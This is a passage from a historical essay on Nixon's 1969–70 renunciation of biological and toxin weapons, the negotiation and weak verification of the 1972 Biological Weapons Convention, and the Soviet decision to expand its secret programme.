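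The Joint Chiefs replied in May, in a memorandum that Mauroni reprints. Wheeler told Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, that the government should not consider arms control for these weapons until it had a national policy, or at least a Defense Department position. He wanted the department to take no action on Fisher's paper until then. The agencies had already spent two and a half years failing to agree on a national policy, so his request amounted to an indefinite delay.

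Meanwhile, scientists outside government were organising. In August 1966, Meselson (1966) wrote to Paul Doty with a plan to collect signatures for a petition to the President. Doty would send an early copy to Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, before the organisers told the press, so the White House knew the petition was coming.

The President's Science Advisory Committee reported to Johnson in December 1966. According to Hornig's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, its members had neither been shown nor thought of a situation in which biological weapons seemed to have significant military value. They considered the risks of large-scale use "essentially impossible to predict". They also doubted that incapacitating germs would be reliable or do much to weaken an enemy's forces in combat.

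Mauroni thinks it unlikely that the committee seriously evaluated the existing American weapons. He writes that its questions were "easily answerable", because the armed forces were developing and testing delivery systems at the time. The committee's warnings of new and more virulent strains give his view some support, since they had little to do with the agents in the stockpile. But the trials had left doubt about the effects on people, and the committee said it had been reviewing the Defense Department's agents for several years. Mauroni also complains that the committee overlooked deterrence. This objection is weaker because the committee asked only for a public statement that the United States would not use biological weapons first, which would have let the country keep its stockpile and its right to retaliate.

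Hornig gave Johnson political reasons for making the statement. The United Nations General Assembly had just voted 91 to 0, with American support, to call on all countries to observe the Geneva Protocol. Hornig feared the United States would lose the benefit of that vote if it stayed vague about biological weapons. He also thought the government could handle the petition "with the least fuss and controversy" if a low-key statement was already on record. McNamara and Nicholas Katzenbach, the Under Secretary of State, agreed that a clearer position would help.

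Johnson made no statement, and the petition arrived on 14 February 1967, signed by more than 5,000 scientists, including 17 Nobel laureates. They asked for a White House study of policy on these weapons, a declaration against using them first, and an end to the use of chemicals against people and crops in Vietnam. Hornig told Johnson that the organisers' concern was serious and "not simply a disguised criticism" of the war. He again recommended a statement, this time also covering chemical weapons, with exceptions for tear gas and herbicides.

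The Joint Chiefs objected. According to the White House's *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons*, a memorandum to Johnson, they wanted to keep the option of using incapacitating agents first until they knew more about how well the agents worked. Johnson had Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, look into a statement anyway. A White House staff member drafted one, and Katzenbach approved it with a small change to the sentence on tear gas and herbicides. The Chiefs answered that a public promise would take away options that belonged to the President. On 3 May McNamara advised against making a statement "now", and the idea went no further.

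The President's scientists had told him that germ weapons had no significant military value, but their advice was not enough to change policy or even to secure a promise of no first use. McNamara seems to have agreed with them, but according to Hornig he did not want to push the matter against the Chiefs "unless there were a clear and urgent reason".

### What had changed by 1969

Nixon's science advisers went much further than Johnson's had, recommending that the United States destroy its stocks of biological weapons. But they had not discovered anything new about the weapons' military value, and the more important changes were political.

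One was the Secretary of Defense. McNamara had declined to challenge the Joint Chiefs, but Laird asked for the review himself, and his office recommended a defensive programme. *The Ban on Biological Weapons* (Ramsden, 1971), an Army major's thesis, cites a *New York Times* report in which Laird acknowledged that he had to overcome the Chiefs' opposition. Laird had been a congressman until January 1969, and he may have understood better than McNamara how little support the programme would have in Congress.

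The nerve gas accidents also supplied the urgent reason that McNamara had lacked. Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, describes how quickly Congress turned against the programmes in 1969. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove the entire $16 million authorisation for offensive chemical and biological research and development. In August, amendments to a defence bill restricted open-air tests of lethal agents, prohibited buying delivery systems for them, and required the Secretary of Defense to report to Congress twice a year. The Senate voted 91 to 0 for controls on testing, transport and storage, according to a Kirkus Reviews (1969) notice of a book by Richard McCarthy, the congressman who led the campaign against the weapons.

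Nixon ordered the review before these summer votes, so they cannot explain why it began, but they do help explain its outcome. If Congress was likely to cut off the money for offensive work anyway, Nixon would lose less by renouncing the weapons, and he could take the credit.

Fisher's condition about nuclear weapons had also been met by then. Countries had negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States completed its ratification on 24 November 1969, the day before Nixon's announcement. The petitioners of 1967 had insisted that no lasting distinction "seems feasible" between chemical and biological warfare, so Johnson had little prospect of satisfying them while American troops were using tear gas. Britain's proposal in the summer of 1969 for a treaty on biological weapons alone gave Nixon a respectable way to treat the two separately.

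Scientists had created some of this political pressure. In May 1969 Doty told British officials about the Senate hearing at which Meselson had testified. He said the senators had at first worried that American deterrence was slipping and thought that perhaps the country should consider what chemical and biological weapons could offer. Meselson had "turned the tide", he said, and the Senate might now act on the Geneva Protocol. Doty was a friend and ally of Meselson's, so he may have exaggerated. But if he was even partly right, scientific advice influenced Nixon through Congress as well as through the official review.

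### Vietnam, tear gas and the chemical arsenal

A more cynical explanation is that Nixon gave up weapons he did not need in order to protect other military interests. Jonathan Tucker, in his review for Issues in Science and Technology, suggests that Nixon may have wanted to deflect criticism of his Vietnam policy while keeping the option to modernise the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon considered more important than biological weapons. Wright also describes the decision as in some respects a compromise, since Nixon renounced the weapons with the least military utility and kept tear gas and herbicides for Vietnam. His promise not to be the first to use incapacitating chemicals also gave up little, because the arsenal contained only one, which Wright calls expensive and unreliable.

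Nixon's officials took care to protect the use of tear gas. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum* (1969), a draft apparently written the day before the Council met, began with a plan to submit the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, followed by a State Department statement on what the United States did not consider the Protocol to prohibit. The government had good reason to expect opposition to this position. When Sweden introduced a United Nations resolution that November declaring that the Protocol covered all chemical agents of warfare, only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it.

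Some foreign scientists saw the connection too. Carl-Göran Hedén, a Swedish microbiologist active in disarmament, wrote on 5 November that he wondered whether the Russians understood how difficult chemical weapons were for the United States while the Vietnam War continued. A few days earlier he had told the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences that the United States was "very nearly ripe to give up its entire BW-effort".

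Arthur Kanegis, a researcher on a Quaker project about the arms industry, made the harshest version of this argument in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1970). He pointed out that biological weapons made up less than a tenth of the chemical and biological arsenal. He also noted that Nixon spoke one day before McCarthy's book came out, and just as news of a massacre by American soldiers at Song My, better known as My Lai, was causing outrage abroad. He thought the speech might have done more to quiet Nixon's critics than to reduce the country's arsenal.

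The massacre did not cause the decision, though the timing may have been convenient. Laird's office was already recommending by 30 October that the country give up offensive biological work, and the press did not break the story of the massacre until mid-November. Hedén's letter also shows that well-informed outsiders expected the change before then.

A more basic problem with the idea of a trade is that Nixon did not have to give up germ weapons to keep tear gas, since a promise not to use germs first would have satisfied the Geneva Protocol. If he hoped to placate critics, he largely failed. In August 1971 Meselson told Doty that a substantial number of senators did not want to ratify the Protocol on the administration's terms for tear gas and herbicides. The chemical weapons programme also suffered. Wright reports that the United States made no chemical weapons from 1969 until December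 1987, and that funding for the chemical and biological programmes fell to its lowest post-war level in 1975. Nixon could have misjudged these outcomes, so they do not rule out a trade as his motive, but they make the decision look less like a clever bargain.

Criticism over Vietnam cannot explain why Nixon chose to renounce biological weapons. The protests were about chemicals, and a President who cared only about satisfying the protesters would have given up one of those. Nixon gave up the weapon that had caused the least public controversy, and the obvious reason is that his advisers thought it was the least useful.

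### Few defenders and an easy gesture

The wish to look peaceful probably mattered as well. Nixon was starting arms talks with the Soviet Union, and Ramsden reports that congressional leaders of both parties thought the announcement would help the talks. Thirty-five of the 43 Republican senators signed a letter praising it, and Western European governments welcomed it. The Soviet Union approved too, although it said Nixon had given in to public pressure. North Vietnam called the announcement a fraud because it left out tear gas and defoliants.

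But a President looking for a peaceful gesture had many to choose from. Renouncing germ weapons was unusually easy because they had few defenders. The Army had a laboratory and a production plant to protect, but little say in the review. The Senate Armed Services Committee, from which the armed services might have expected support, had voted to end the offensive research. Ramsden found no public opposition from the military once Nixon had decided.

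The programme's support was weak partly for political reasons and partly because the weapons had low military value. More people would have supported it if commanders had expected to win battles with germs. The armed services had concluded that the weapons were of little use largely from their own experience and priorities, so Nixon might have heard that germ weapons were dispensable even if the President's Science Advisory Committee had never studied them. Without the scientists, however, Kissinger and Laird would have had only their own judgement to set against the Joint Chiefs on a technical military question.

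### The toxins decision

Nixon's statement of November 1969 did not mention toxins. An unnamed White House official later told the *New York Times*, in a report that the Federation of American Scientists reprinted, that the omission "was a slip-up". It left a large gap because the Pentagon was arguing that toxins counted as chemical weapons, which Nixon had decided to keep. Kanegis cited press reports that the Army had 20,000 bullets containing a toxin.

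American military publications had until recently classed toxins as biological. The United Nations experts had called them chemicals in their report that summer, and a Pentagon official told Kanegis that the department "certainly" accepted the new definition. Kanegis was suspicious because Ivan Bennett had led the team that wrote the relevant chapter, and Bennett told him that the team's staff had been in touch with the Pentagon every day. Bennett said he had acted as a private scientist. The definition was defensible, since toxins are not alive. But if Nixon had adopted it as policy, the Army could have kept growing bacteria for weapons as long as it used only the toxins.

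The government held a separate review of toxins, whose papers Mauroni includes in his collection. The agencies considered three options:

- keep the option of making toxin weapons by any method
- give up toxins taken from living organisms, but keep the option of making them chemically
- give up all toxin weapons, however they were made

DuBridge and Laird favoured the middle option, and Kissinger at first agreed with them. According to the *New York Times* report, the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency urged Nixon to ban toxins altogether.

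The middle option would have closed the factories that grew bacteria while keeping synthetic toxins available in case one later proved useful. But the government would have had to defend in public a weapon that nobody could yet make on a useful scale. In *What Policy for Toxins?*, a paper he sent to Kissinger in January, Meselson (1970) wrote that direct chemical synthesis of some toxins was still several years away, and that extraction from organisms would probably remain the cheapest way to get the bacterial ones.

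Meselson advised Kissinger not to settle the question by definition, and considered instead what toxins would add to the country's nerve gas. He concluded that they would add very little, because nerve gas was better suited to a battlefield and the United States already had plenty of it. A more powerful toxin might reduce the weight of munitions an army had to transport, but the saving would hardly matter. He estimated that chemical warfare in Europe would require only tens of tons of nerve gas munitions a day, while American forces in Vietnam were using thousands of tons of ordinary munitions a day.

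Meselson conceded that toxins might have one real advantage, since the United States had no satisfactory incapacitating chemical and scientists might develop a toxin that could do the job. But Nixon had promised to use incapacitating chemicals only in retaliation, and Meselson saw no major need for them for that purpose.

Meselson then extended his argument about weaker states to toxins, which he thought might tempt countries unwilling to accept the disgrace and uncertainty of germ weapons. He wrote that no nation appeared to have operational toxin weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the reports of the Army's bullets unless he meant only weapons for use over large areas. A ban would also let the government convert the Pine Bluff plant completely and do its defensive research with little or no secrecy, which would give other countries more reason to believe in the renunciation.

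Meselson's last argument was openly political. He argued that a toxin programme would make Nixon look insincere, even to his usual supporters, and quoted a *Washington Post* editorial saying that the President could "scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism". This argument probably mattered most to the White House, although Meselson, a biologist, had no special expertise in how the public would judge a President.

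Nixon renounced all toxin weapons on 14 February 1970. The White House explained that a plant making toxins in quantity would resemble one making germs, so it would be hard to know whether a country was producing only toxins. This is a good argument against making toxins from bacteria, but a much weaker one against the middle option of allowing chemical synthesis, since a factory for that need not look like a germ plant. The main objection to the middle option was that few people would understand or trust a promise that depended on how the government had made the poison. The *New York Times* reported that the diplomats worried about the practical and propaganda effects of continued production.

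Political considerations took Nixon further on toxins than his official science adviser had recommended. His published reasons for the November decision had little bearing on toxins, which cannot cause epidemics, but having renounced disease as a weapon, he had his own credibility to protect. He was free to protect it because the experts on both sides were arguing about a possible future use. Neither Meselson's paper nor the middle option assumed that the country needed toxin weapons in 1970.

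### Where the historians disagree

Ramsden gives the expert case the most weight. He considers public pressure, the wish for arms control and the practical problems of using germ weapons, and concludes that the practical problems were the "final overriding factor" for Nixon. But he wrote within two years of the announcement and had no access to secret papers. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency helped him with background material, while the National Security Council and the Defense Department told him little. He therefore relied heavily on the reasons officials chose to give in public, and they would probably have given the same reasons whether the expert case had persuaded Nixon or merely given him an excuse.

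Wright is more careful, saying the precise reasons "remain obscure". She accepts that the government saw little military value in the weapons, and thinks it may also have been responding to scientists' unease about the military use of biology. Her evidence for the unease is what the head of the arms control agency later told the Senate in support of a ban, which is weak evidence of Nixon's thinking in 1969. She suggests that the decisive factor may have been the fear that cheap weapons would spread to weaker countries. Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, made that case at the National Academy of Sciences in October 1969, arguing that the spread of these weapons would reduce American power. If that fear was decisive, the scientists still mattered a great deal, since Meselson had been making the same argument to the government for years. But Kissinger's decision paper began with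 the nuclear deterrent, and that seems a better guide to what he wanted Nixon to consider first.

Tucker's account in Issues in Science and Technology gives the smallest role to honest expert advice. He argues that Nixon was telling other countries that germ weapons had little military utility, and that the secret trials made this claim misleading. On this view, the expert case served mainly to justify the renunciation.

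The records the government has since released count against this view, because Laird and Kissinger also argued against germ weapons in secret, when they had no foreign governments to mislead. They seem to have believed that a nuclear power had little use for germ weapons, which could be true even if the weapons could kill a great many people. Tucker is more convincing about Nixon's public explanation, in which Nixon used the scientists' findings selectively and replaced the better argument with a more frightening one about epidemics.

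Mauroni also distrusts the scientists, but because he thinks they exaggerated the dangers and ignored what the military knew. He adds that Nixon's Defense Department did not seem to agree with them. He is right about the Joint Chiefs at the start of the review but wrong about Laird's office, which reached much the same conclusion as the President's Science Advisory Committee.

The evidence suggests that Nixon acted in 1969 for political reasons, and that he chose to give up biological weapons because they had little military value. Without the accidents, the protests and a willing Secretary of Defense, the scientists' advice would probably have had no more effect than Hornig's memorandum. Nixon may not have needed the scientists themselves, because Laird and much of the military already thought biological weapons were dispensable, but he did need that judgement to be widely shared. Tear gas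 had brought him far more criticism than biological weapons, and scientists had petitioned against it too, yet he kept it because American troops were using it every day. He would probably have kept biological weapons as well if his advisers had found them nearly as useful.

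## From the renunciation to the 1972 Convention

Britain had proposed a treaty against germ weapons fifteen months before Nixon renounced them. On 6 August 1968 it submitted a working paper on "microbiological" warfare to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the main arms control forum in Geneva. Fulbright cited the paper as one of his reasons for holding the hearing at which Meselson testified, and the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations reprinted the paper with the transcript.

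The Geneva Protocol did not ban making biological or chemical weapons, and the British thought a new treaty could close this and other gaps if it covered only biological weapons. Governments had already tried to ban the production and stockpiling of both at the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1937 but could not agree, according to the State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*.

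Gas was harder to ban because armies had used it on a huge scale and some governments thought they might need it again. They were unlikely to stop making it without inspections they trusted, and they disagreed about whether the existing ban covered tear gas. Few governments valued germ weapons as highly, and no major army was known to rely on them. The working paper said that nobody had established their use in war, but this overlooked Japan's attacks on Chinese towns in the Second World War.

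Britain had little to lose militarily from the proposal because, on its own military judgement, it had already given up its germ weapons programme in the 1950s. It had given up its chemical weapons in the same period, but it left gas out of the proposal because the United States and others would not accept a ban that covered it. British scientists did not think the country was safe from germ attack, and in the 1960s researchers from Porton Down, the defence laboratory in Wiltshire, were still releasing supposedly harmless bacteria and particles in southern England to find out how vulnerable it was.

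Britain presented a draft treaty on 10 July 1969 and revised it in August. Nixon associated the United States with the draft's principles and objectives when he announced the renunciation that November. The British added toxins to the draft in 1970, after Nixon had renounced those too.

### The Soviet change of position

The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons, and proposed one to the United Nations General Assembly in the autumn of 1969. The Office of the Historian lists a conversation about the proposal between Rogers and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. The Soviet government argued that the Geneva Protocol had always treated the two together, and that a treaty on biological weapons alone might encourage a chemical arms race. Many non-aligned countries agreed. The proposal also embarrassed the United States, which meant to keep both tear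 gas and nerve gas.

The deadlock ended on 30 March 1971, when the Soviet Union presented a draft treaty covering only biological and toxin weapons. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon that it included most of the important ideas in the British draft. He was summarising a memorandum from Rogers, who thought the Soviets had moved from propaganda to serious negotiation. Their reasons are unclear. They had probably seen that the United States would not give up gas without inspection, and a biological weapons treaty without inspections would put them at little disadvantage whatever they intended to do.

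| | British draft, 1969 | Soviet draft, 1971 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the weapons | Banned | No separate ban | No separate ban |
| Production and possession | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Research | Banned if aimed at production | Not named | Not named |
| Toxins | Added in 1970 | Included | Included |
| On-site inspection | None | None | None |
| Further talks on chemical weapons | Promised | Promised | Promised |

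The Americans agreed to negotiate from the Soviet text. Rogers saw no need to insist on a separate ban on use, since a country barred from possessing a weapon could not lawfully have one to use. He asked only for a sentence in the preamble saying that the parties meant to rule out use. This left a small gap, because countries that had reserved the right under the Geneva Protocol to retaliate with germs could keep those reservations.

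American negotiators had instructions to reject any clause implying that the Geneva Protocol prohibited tear gas or herbicides in war. Rogers was not sure whether this would delay the treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the convention on 5 August 1971. Other members of the Geneva conference then won some changes, including a stronger commitment on chemical weapons. On 16 December the General Assembly commended the treaty by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*.

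### What the treaty bans

Article I of the Convention prohibits parties from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It does not list forbidden organisms. A laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but keeping more than any vaccine programme could need would break the treaty. Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

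Because the ban is defined by purpose, it covers agents nobody had discovered in 1972, which has mattered more as biology has advanced. But this also makes a breach hard to prove, because an inspector who finds a fermentation tank has to work out what its owner wants it for, and vaccine makers need similar tanks.

Negotiators dropped Britain's proposed ban on research aimed at production. The treaty forbids parties to "develop" the weapons but does not define where research ends and development begins. This suited the United States, because Nixon's decision allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological agents for defensive purposes.

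Article II gave each party nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy its weapons or convert them to peaceful use, but did not require observers. Article III forbids parties to pass the weapons to anyone or help anyone make them. It is the article most relevant to Meselson's worry about weaker states, although it does nothing about know-how already in print.

A party that suspects another of cheating may complain to the United Nations Security Council under Article VI, and the parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Britain's 1969 draft would have let a country that believed it was under biological attack ask the Secretary-General directly for an investigation. In the final treaty every complaint goes to the Council, where the treaty's three depositary governments, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, each had a veto. No country used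 Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation, and the United States, Britain and France voted against.

Article IX commits the parties to continue negotiating in good faith towards a ban on chemical weapons. Both the British and the Soviet drafts had included such a promise, and it was all that remained of the Soviet demand for a single treaty covering both kinds of weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993, so those who feared that a separate biological weapons treaty would leave chemical weapons without a similar ban were right for two decades. A joint treaty probably would not have come any sooner.

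### Signature and the wait in the Senate

Rogers suggested a signing ceremony in early February 1972. He wanted Nixon there because of his "identification with this issue", but thought the State Department was a more suitable place than the White House, since the treaty "does not rank in importance" with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet government cared a good deal about whether Nixon attended. In the State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, tells Kissinger that Moscow is asking for an answer, and Kissinger replies that he has strongly recommended that Nixon attend.

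The three governments held ceremonies in Washington, London and Moscow on 10 April. Nixon and Kissinger met in the Oval Office for 22 minutes afterwards. The Miller Center's *Conversation No. 705-13*, an archivists' log of the tape, lists the topics but not the words. They discussed the press coverage of Nixon's speech, particularly a passage on the duty of great powers not to encourage others to use force. The passage was probably aimed at Soviet support for North Vietnam, which had just begun an offensive. Most of the other topics concerned Vietnam, Dobrynin or Nixon's coming trip to Moscow.

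Judging by the log, on the day of signing they seem to have been interested in the treaty mainly for its effect on relations with Moscow. The log doesn't show what they thought of the terms. The State Department's *Preface* to the official documents calls the two men "sometimes reluctant proponents of arms control" who mostly accepted what the bureaucracy agreed on, with "occasional grumbling" on the tapes. Kissinger did see the political value of the subject. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, he briefed the White House staff the day after the 1969 announcement to make the point that Johnson could not have achieved as much.

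Nixon sent the treaty to the Senate on 10 August 1972, saying it would "enhance the security of the United States and the world community", according to the Nixon Foundation. The Senate did not act on it for more than two years because the Foreign Relations Committee wanted to settle the Geneva Protocol first, and disagreement over tear gas and herbicides was holding that up. Senators had no major objection to the biological weapons treaty itself.

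Meselson and Doty tried to free it in 1972 with a draft statement for Nixon to issue when he sent the Senate the germ treaty. They gave him three ways out:

- ask the International Court of Justice whether the Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, and accept its opinion if the General Assembly did
- promise not to use them first if two thirds or three quarters of the parties would accept the same rule
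- promise not to use them first without waiting for anyone

They thought the second and third had the best chance in the Senate, and told Kissinger that new evidence showed tear gas and herbicides had only "marginal value". The same argument had succeeded against biological weapons, but it failed against tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff drafted a memorandum recommending that Nixon keep the option of first use. Kissinger wrote "Hold for next session of Congress" on it and never sent it to Nixon, according to the Office of the Historian.

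President Ford settled the question of herbicides and tear gas after American troops had left Vietnam. His administration offered to give up their first use in war, with a few exceptions such as rescue missions and clearing plants around bases. The Senate unanimously approved the Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention together on 16 December 1974. Ford ratified both in January 1975, and the Convention entered into force on 26 March.

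### Does a useless weapon need inspectors?

In his 1971 memorandum, Kissinger explained to Nixon why the treaty could do without inspection. He wrote that on-site checks "could not possibly be effective without also being extraordinarily intrusive" for both the United States and the Soviet Union, and that biological weapons had "questionable utility". All the agencies therefore considered complaints to the United Nations "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons".

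The "hence" is a mistake, because a system can be the best one available and still be inadequate. Whether this one was adequate depended on the other premise, that the weapons were of too little use for anyone to gain much by cheating.

That premise has some force, because a treaty on a nearly useless weapon can work with much weaker checks than a treaty on a valuable one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would lose 20 units if caught with a hidden stockpile and would benefit from the stockpile only if it wasn't caught. If the stockpile is worth 1 unit, a detection chance of about 5 per cent is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. If it is worth 20, the chance has to be 50 per cent.

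A country's incentive to cheat on a weapons ban depends on how useful it thinks the weapons are to itself. American officials had concluded that germ weapons were of little use to the United States, and they assumed the Soviet Union would conclude the same about itself. It did not, and it violated the 1972 Convention on a very large scale. The treaty may also have made cheating slightly more attractive, because a country that secretly keeps its weapons gains more once its rivals have given up theirs and relaxed.

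The argument for going without inspectors also fits badly with the reasons for wanting a treaty, which would seem unnecessary if no government had anything to gain by cheating. Meselson and others had warned that weaker states might find germ weapons very useful. If they were right, some governments had a good deal to gain by cheating, and the argument does not apply to them.

The British made a better argument in 1968. They accepted that no one could verify a ban on germ weapons in the usual sense, because the organisms have medical uses and makers need little special equipment. They thought the choice was between a treaty without inspection and no treaty. Even an unverified ban puts cheats in breach of the law, gives honest governments a reason not to acquire the weapons, and forbids parties to help others acquire them. This argument holds even if the weapons are useful, as long as the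 treaty does not lull anyone into neglecting defences or intelligence.

France was the only country to abstain in the General Assembly vote. Its representative cited the lack of effective international controls and a fear of weakening the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas. France banned biological weapons in its own law in 1972. China, which had taken no part in the negotiations, called the treaty a sham, chiefly because it left out chemical weapons. At the first review conference in 1980, Sweden tried unsuccessfully to amend the treaty to separate fact-finding from the Security Council's political judgement.

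Few in Washington objected. Even the Joint Chiefs helped prepare the instructions for negotiating a treaty without inspectors, although their representative had stressed in 1969 how little the United States could learn without them. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in December 1974 that compliance would be hard to verify but that the weapons' military usefulness was doubtful. He warned against treating the treaty as a precedent for other agreements, which suggests that he knew how much depended on the weapons' doubtful usefulness.

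### What the unilateral decision cost

Nixon's renunciation left the United States with almost nothing to trade for inspection, because the country had already promised to destroy its weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. It also had less reason to ask for inspection, since almost any treaty would now be a gain. Kissinger and Rogers both recommended the treaty because it would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted unilaterally.

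American officials treated chemical weapons, which they still had and valued, quite differently from biological weapons. When Nixon ordered a review of a possible chemical treaty in 1972, he told the agencies to concentrate on verification methods and how well they would work. One option would have banned making and transferring chemical weapons but left existing stocks alone. Kissinger wrote beside it, "How could we monitor?", and had his staff answer the question, which he had not pursued for biological weapons about a year earlier.

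The loss of bargaining power was probably small, though. The American stockpile was tiny and perishable, and the Soviet Union refused intrusive inspection in nearly every arms negotiation until the late 1980s, including those where the United States had far more to offer. The Americans did not want foreign inspectors in their own laboratories either. Keeping the weapons until Moscow accepted inspection would most likely have meant no treaty in the 1970s. The loss of interest was more serious, because a government that still cared what the Soviets were doing might have spent more on finding out by other means.

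### Attempts to add verification

The parties began to repair the treaty in 1986, when they agreed to exchange information every year about their laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. These reports are voluntary in practice, and many governments have never sent them regularly. In 1991 the parties asked a group of experts to study whether verification was technically possible. The group reported in 1993 that a combination of measures could help, though no single one would be enough.

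Formal negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. Negotiators had a complete draft by the spring of 2001, which would have required governments to declare their most relevant facilities, accept visits to them, and allow investigations when another party suspected a breach. The United States rejected it that July. American officials said that it would not catch cheats, and that it would expose secret defence work and drug companies' trade secrets. This was much the same objection as in 1971, that inspection would be ineffective and intrusive. By 2001, however, the Soviet violations were public knowledge, so nobody could still argue that checks were unnecessary because cheating was pointless.

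The talks collapsed, and the parties did not seriously take up verification again until 2022, when a review conference set up a working group whose seven topics included compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes the group's two-week meeting in August 2025, where a collected draft of its conclusions circulated for the first time. The session ended with only a procedural report. According to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), delegates were still debating on the last day what "consensus" would mean for a proposed body of scientific advisers.

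They had made much more progress by August 2026. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the researcher Richard Guthrie reports that the treaty's secretariat counted 93.5 per cent of the text as agreed, either formally or in informal talks. The figure overstates the progress, since every paragraph is provisional until the whole report is adopted and the unsettled ones include the hardest. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all parties.

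The verification passage is also modest. It would set up another working group to discuss the subject. In August, delegates argued mostly about what that group could discuss and whether its proposals could be binding. They agreed on almost all of the topics on the final day. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

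The group's tenth session, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, is its last before its mandate runs out (United Nations, *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*, 2026). If the session succeeds, a review conference in 2027 can start the new discussions on verification, though the treaty would still have no inspectors.

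## Why the Soviet Union reached the opposite conclusion

Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, just after the UN General Assembly had commended the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed the treaty the following April and violated it from the day it came into force.

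*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) is the fullest account of the programme. It relies heavily on interviews with former weapons scientists, because Russia still keeps the papers on the decision secret and the officers who ran the programme have only ever denied it. The scientists knew their own institutes well but lacked the clearance to know why the leadership acted, so the evidence is much better on what the Soviet Union built than on its motives.

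### A programme in decline

The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in 1928 and expanded the work after the Second World War. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that some of the scientists thought the expansion was prompted mainly by an article and a book by Theodor Rosebury, who had worked in the wartime American programme. This supports Meselson's argument that American work on germs helped other countries, although here it helped a superpower.

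Igor Domaradskij, later a senior scientist in the programme, recalled that by the late 1960s it was so unproductive that the military command considered closing it. According to Zilinskas, this was probably because most senior defence officials had come to believe that nuclear weapons were far superior to germs and gas, and because Soviet biology was backward after the country's leaders had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, until 1964. So in 1969 many Soviet officers seem to have viewed germ weapons much as Nixon's advisers did.

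The Americans did not know this. Their intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet chemical and biological capabilities in 1969, which Mauroni reprints, but that autumn officials still admitted they knew little about the biological side.

| Subject | What American officials said in late 1969 | What later accounts describe |
|---|---|---|
| Production | "Zero capability" to detect it without inspectors | An institute in Sverdlovsk, staffed from 1949, whose main job was mass production |
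| Military plans | No information on exercises with biological weapons | Weapons meant for rear areas and whole populations, though the war plans are still secret |
| Overall strength | Very limited knowledge of capabilities and intentions | Nine agents turned into weapons by the early 1970s, in a programme that had stalled |

Better intelligence might not have changed Nixon's mind. An accurate estimate in 1969 would have described a fairly small programme that some Soviet commanders wanted to end, and his advisers would have found that reassuring. Their mistake was to assume that Soviet opinion would not change.

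### What the scientists promised

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted and politically ambitious biochemist, did the most to change it. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, aged about 36, and soon afterwards became one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that new techniques in molecular biology could solve the scientific problems of biological weapons. He wanted a long-term commitment on the scale of the Soviet nuclear programme.

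The account of this memorandum comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who later defected to Britain. He had never read it and was repeating what friends in the Academy told him. But Zilinskas reports that nearly all the former scientists agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential person in winning support for the new programme.

Several of them also said that he had little personal interest in weapons. He wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West, and influence over who received it. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but it fits what his colleagues said about him.

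Ovchinnikov was making a forecast, while the American advisers had mostly judged existing weapons. Both could have been right, since a weapon can be of little use today and still be worth improving. American scientists did not publish the founding experiments of genetic engineering until 1972 and 1973, so if the Soviet leaders made their decision by the end of 1971, they committed themselves to a technique that nobody had yet demonstrated. Among the Americans, the Joint Chiefs had come closest to Ovchinnikov's reasoning when they argued for a hedge against the kind of technological surprise that the Soviet Union set out to achieve.

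His main ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the Defence Ministry's biological directorate since the 1950s. Genetic engineering gave Smirnov an answer to the officers who thought the programme useless. Few people could challenge him, because the programme was more secret than the nuclear one and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left military questions largely to the Defence Ministry.

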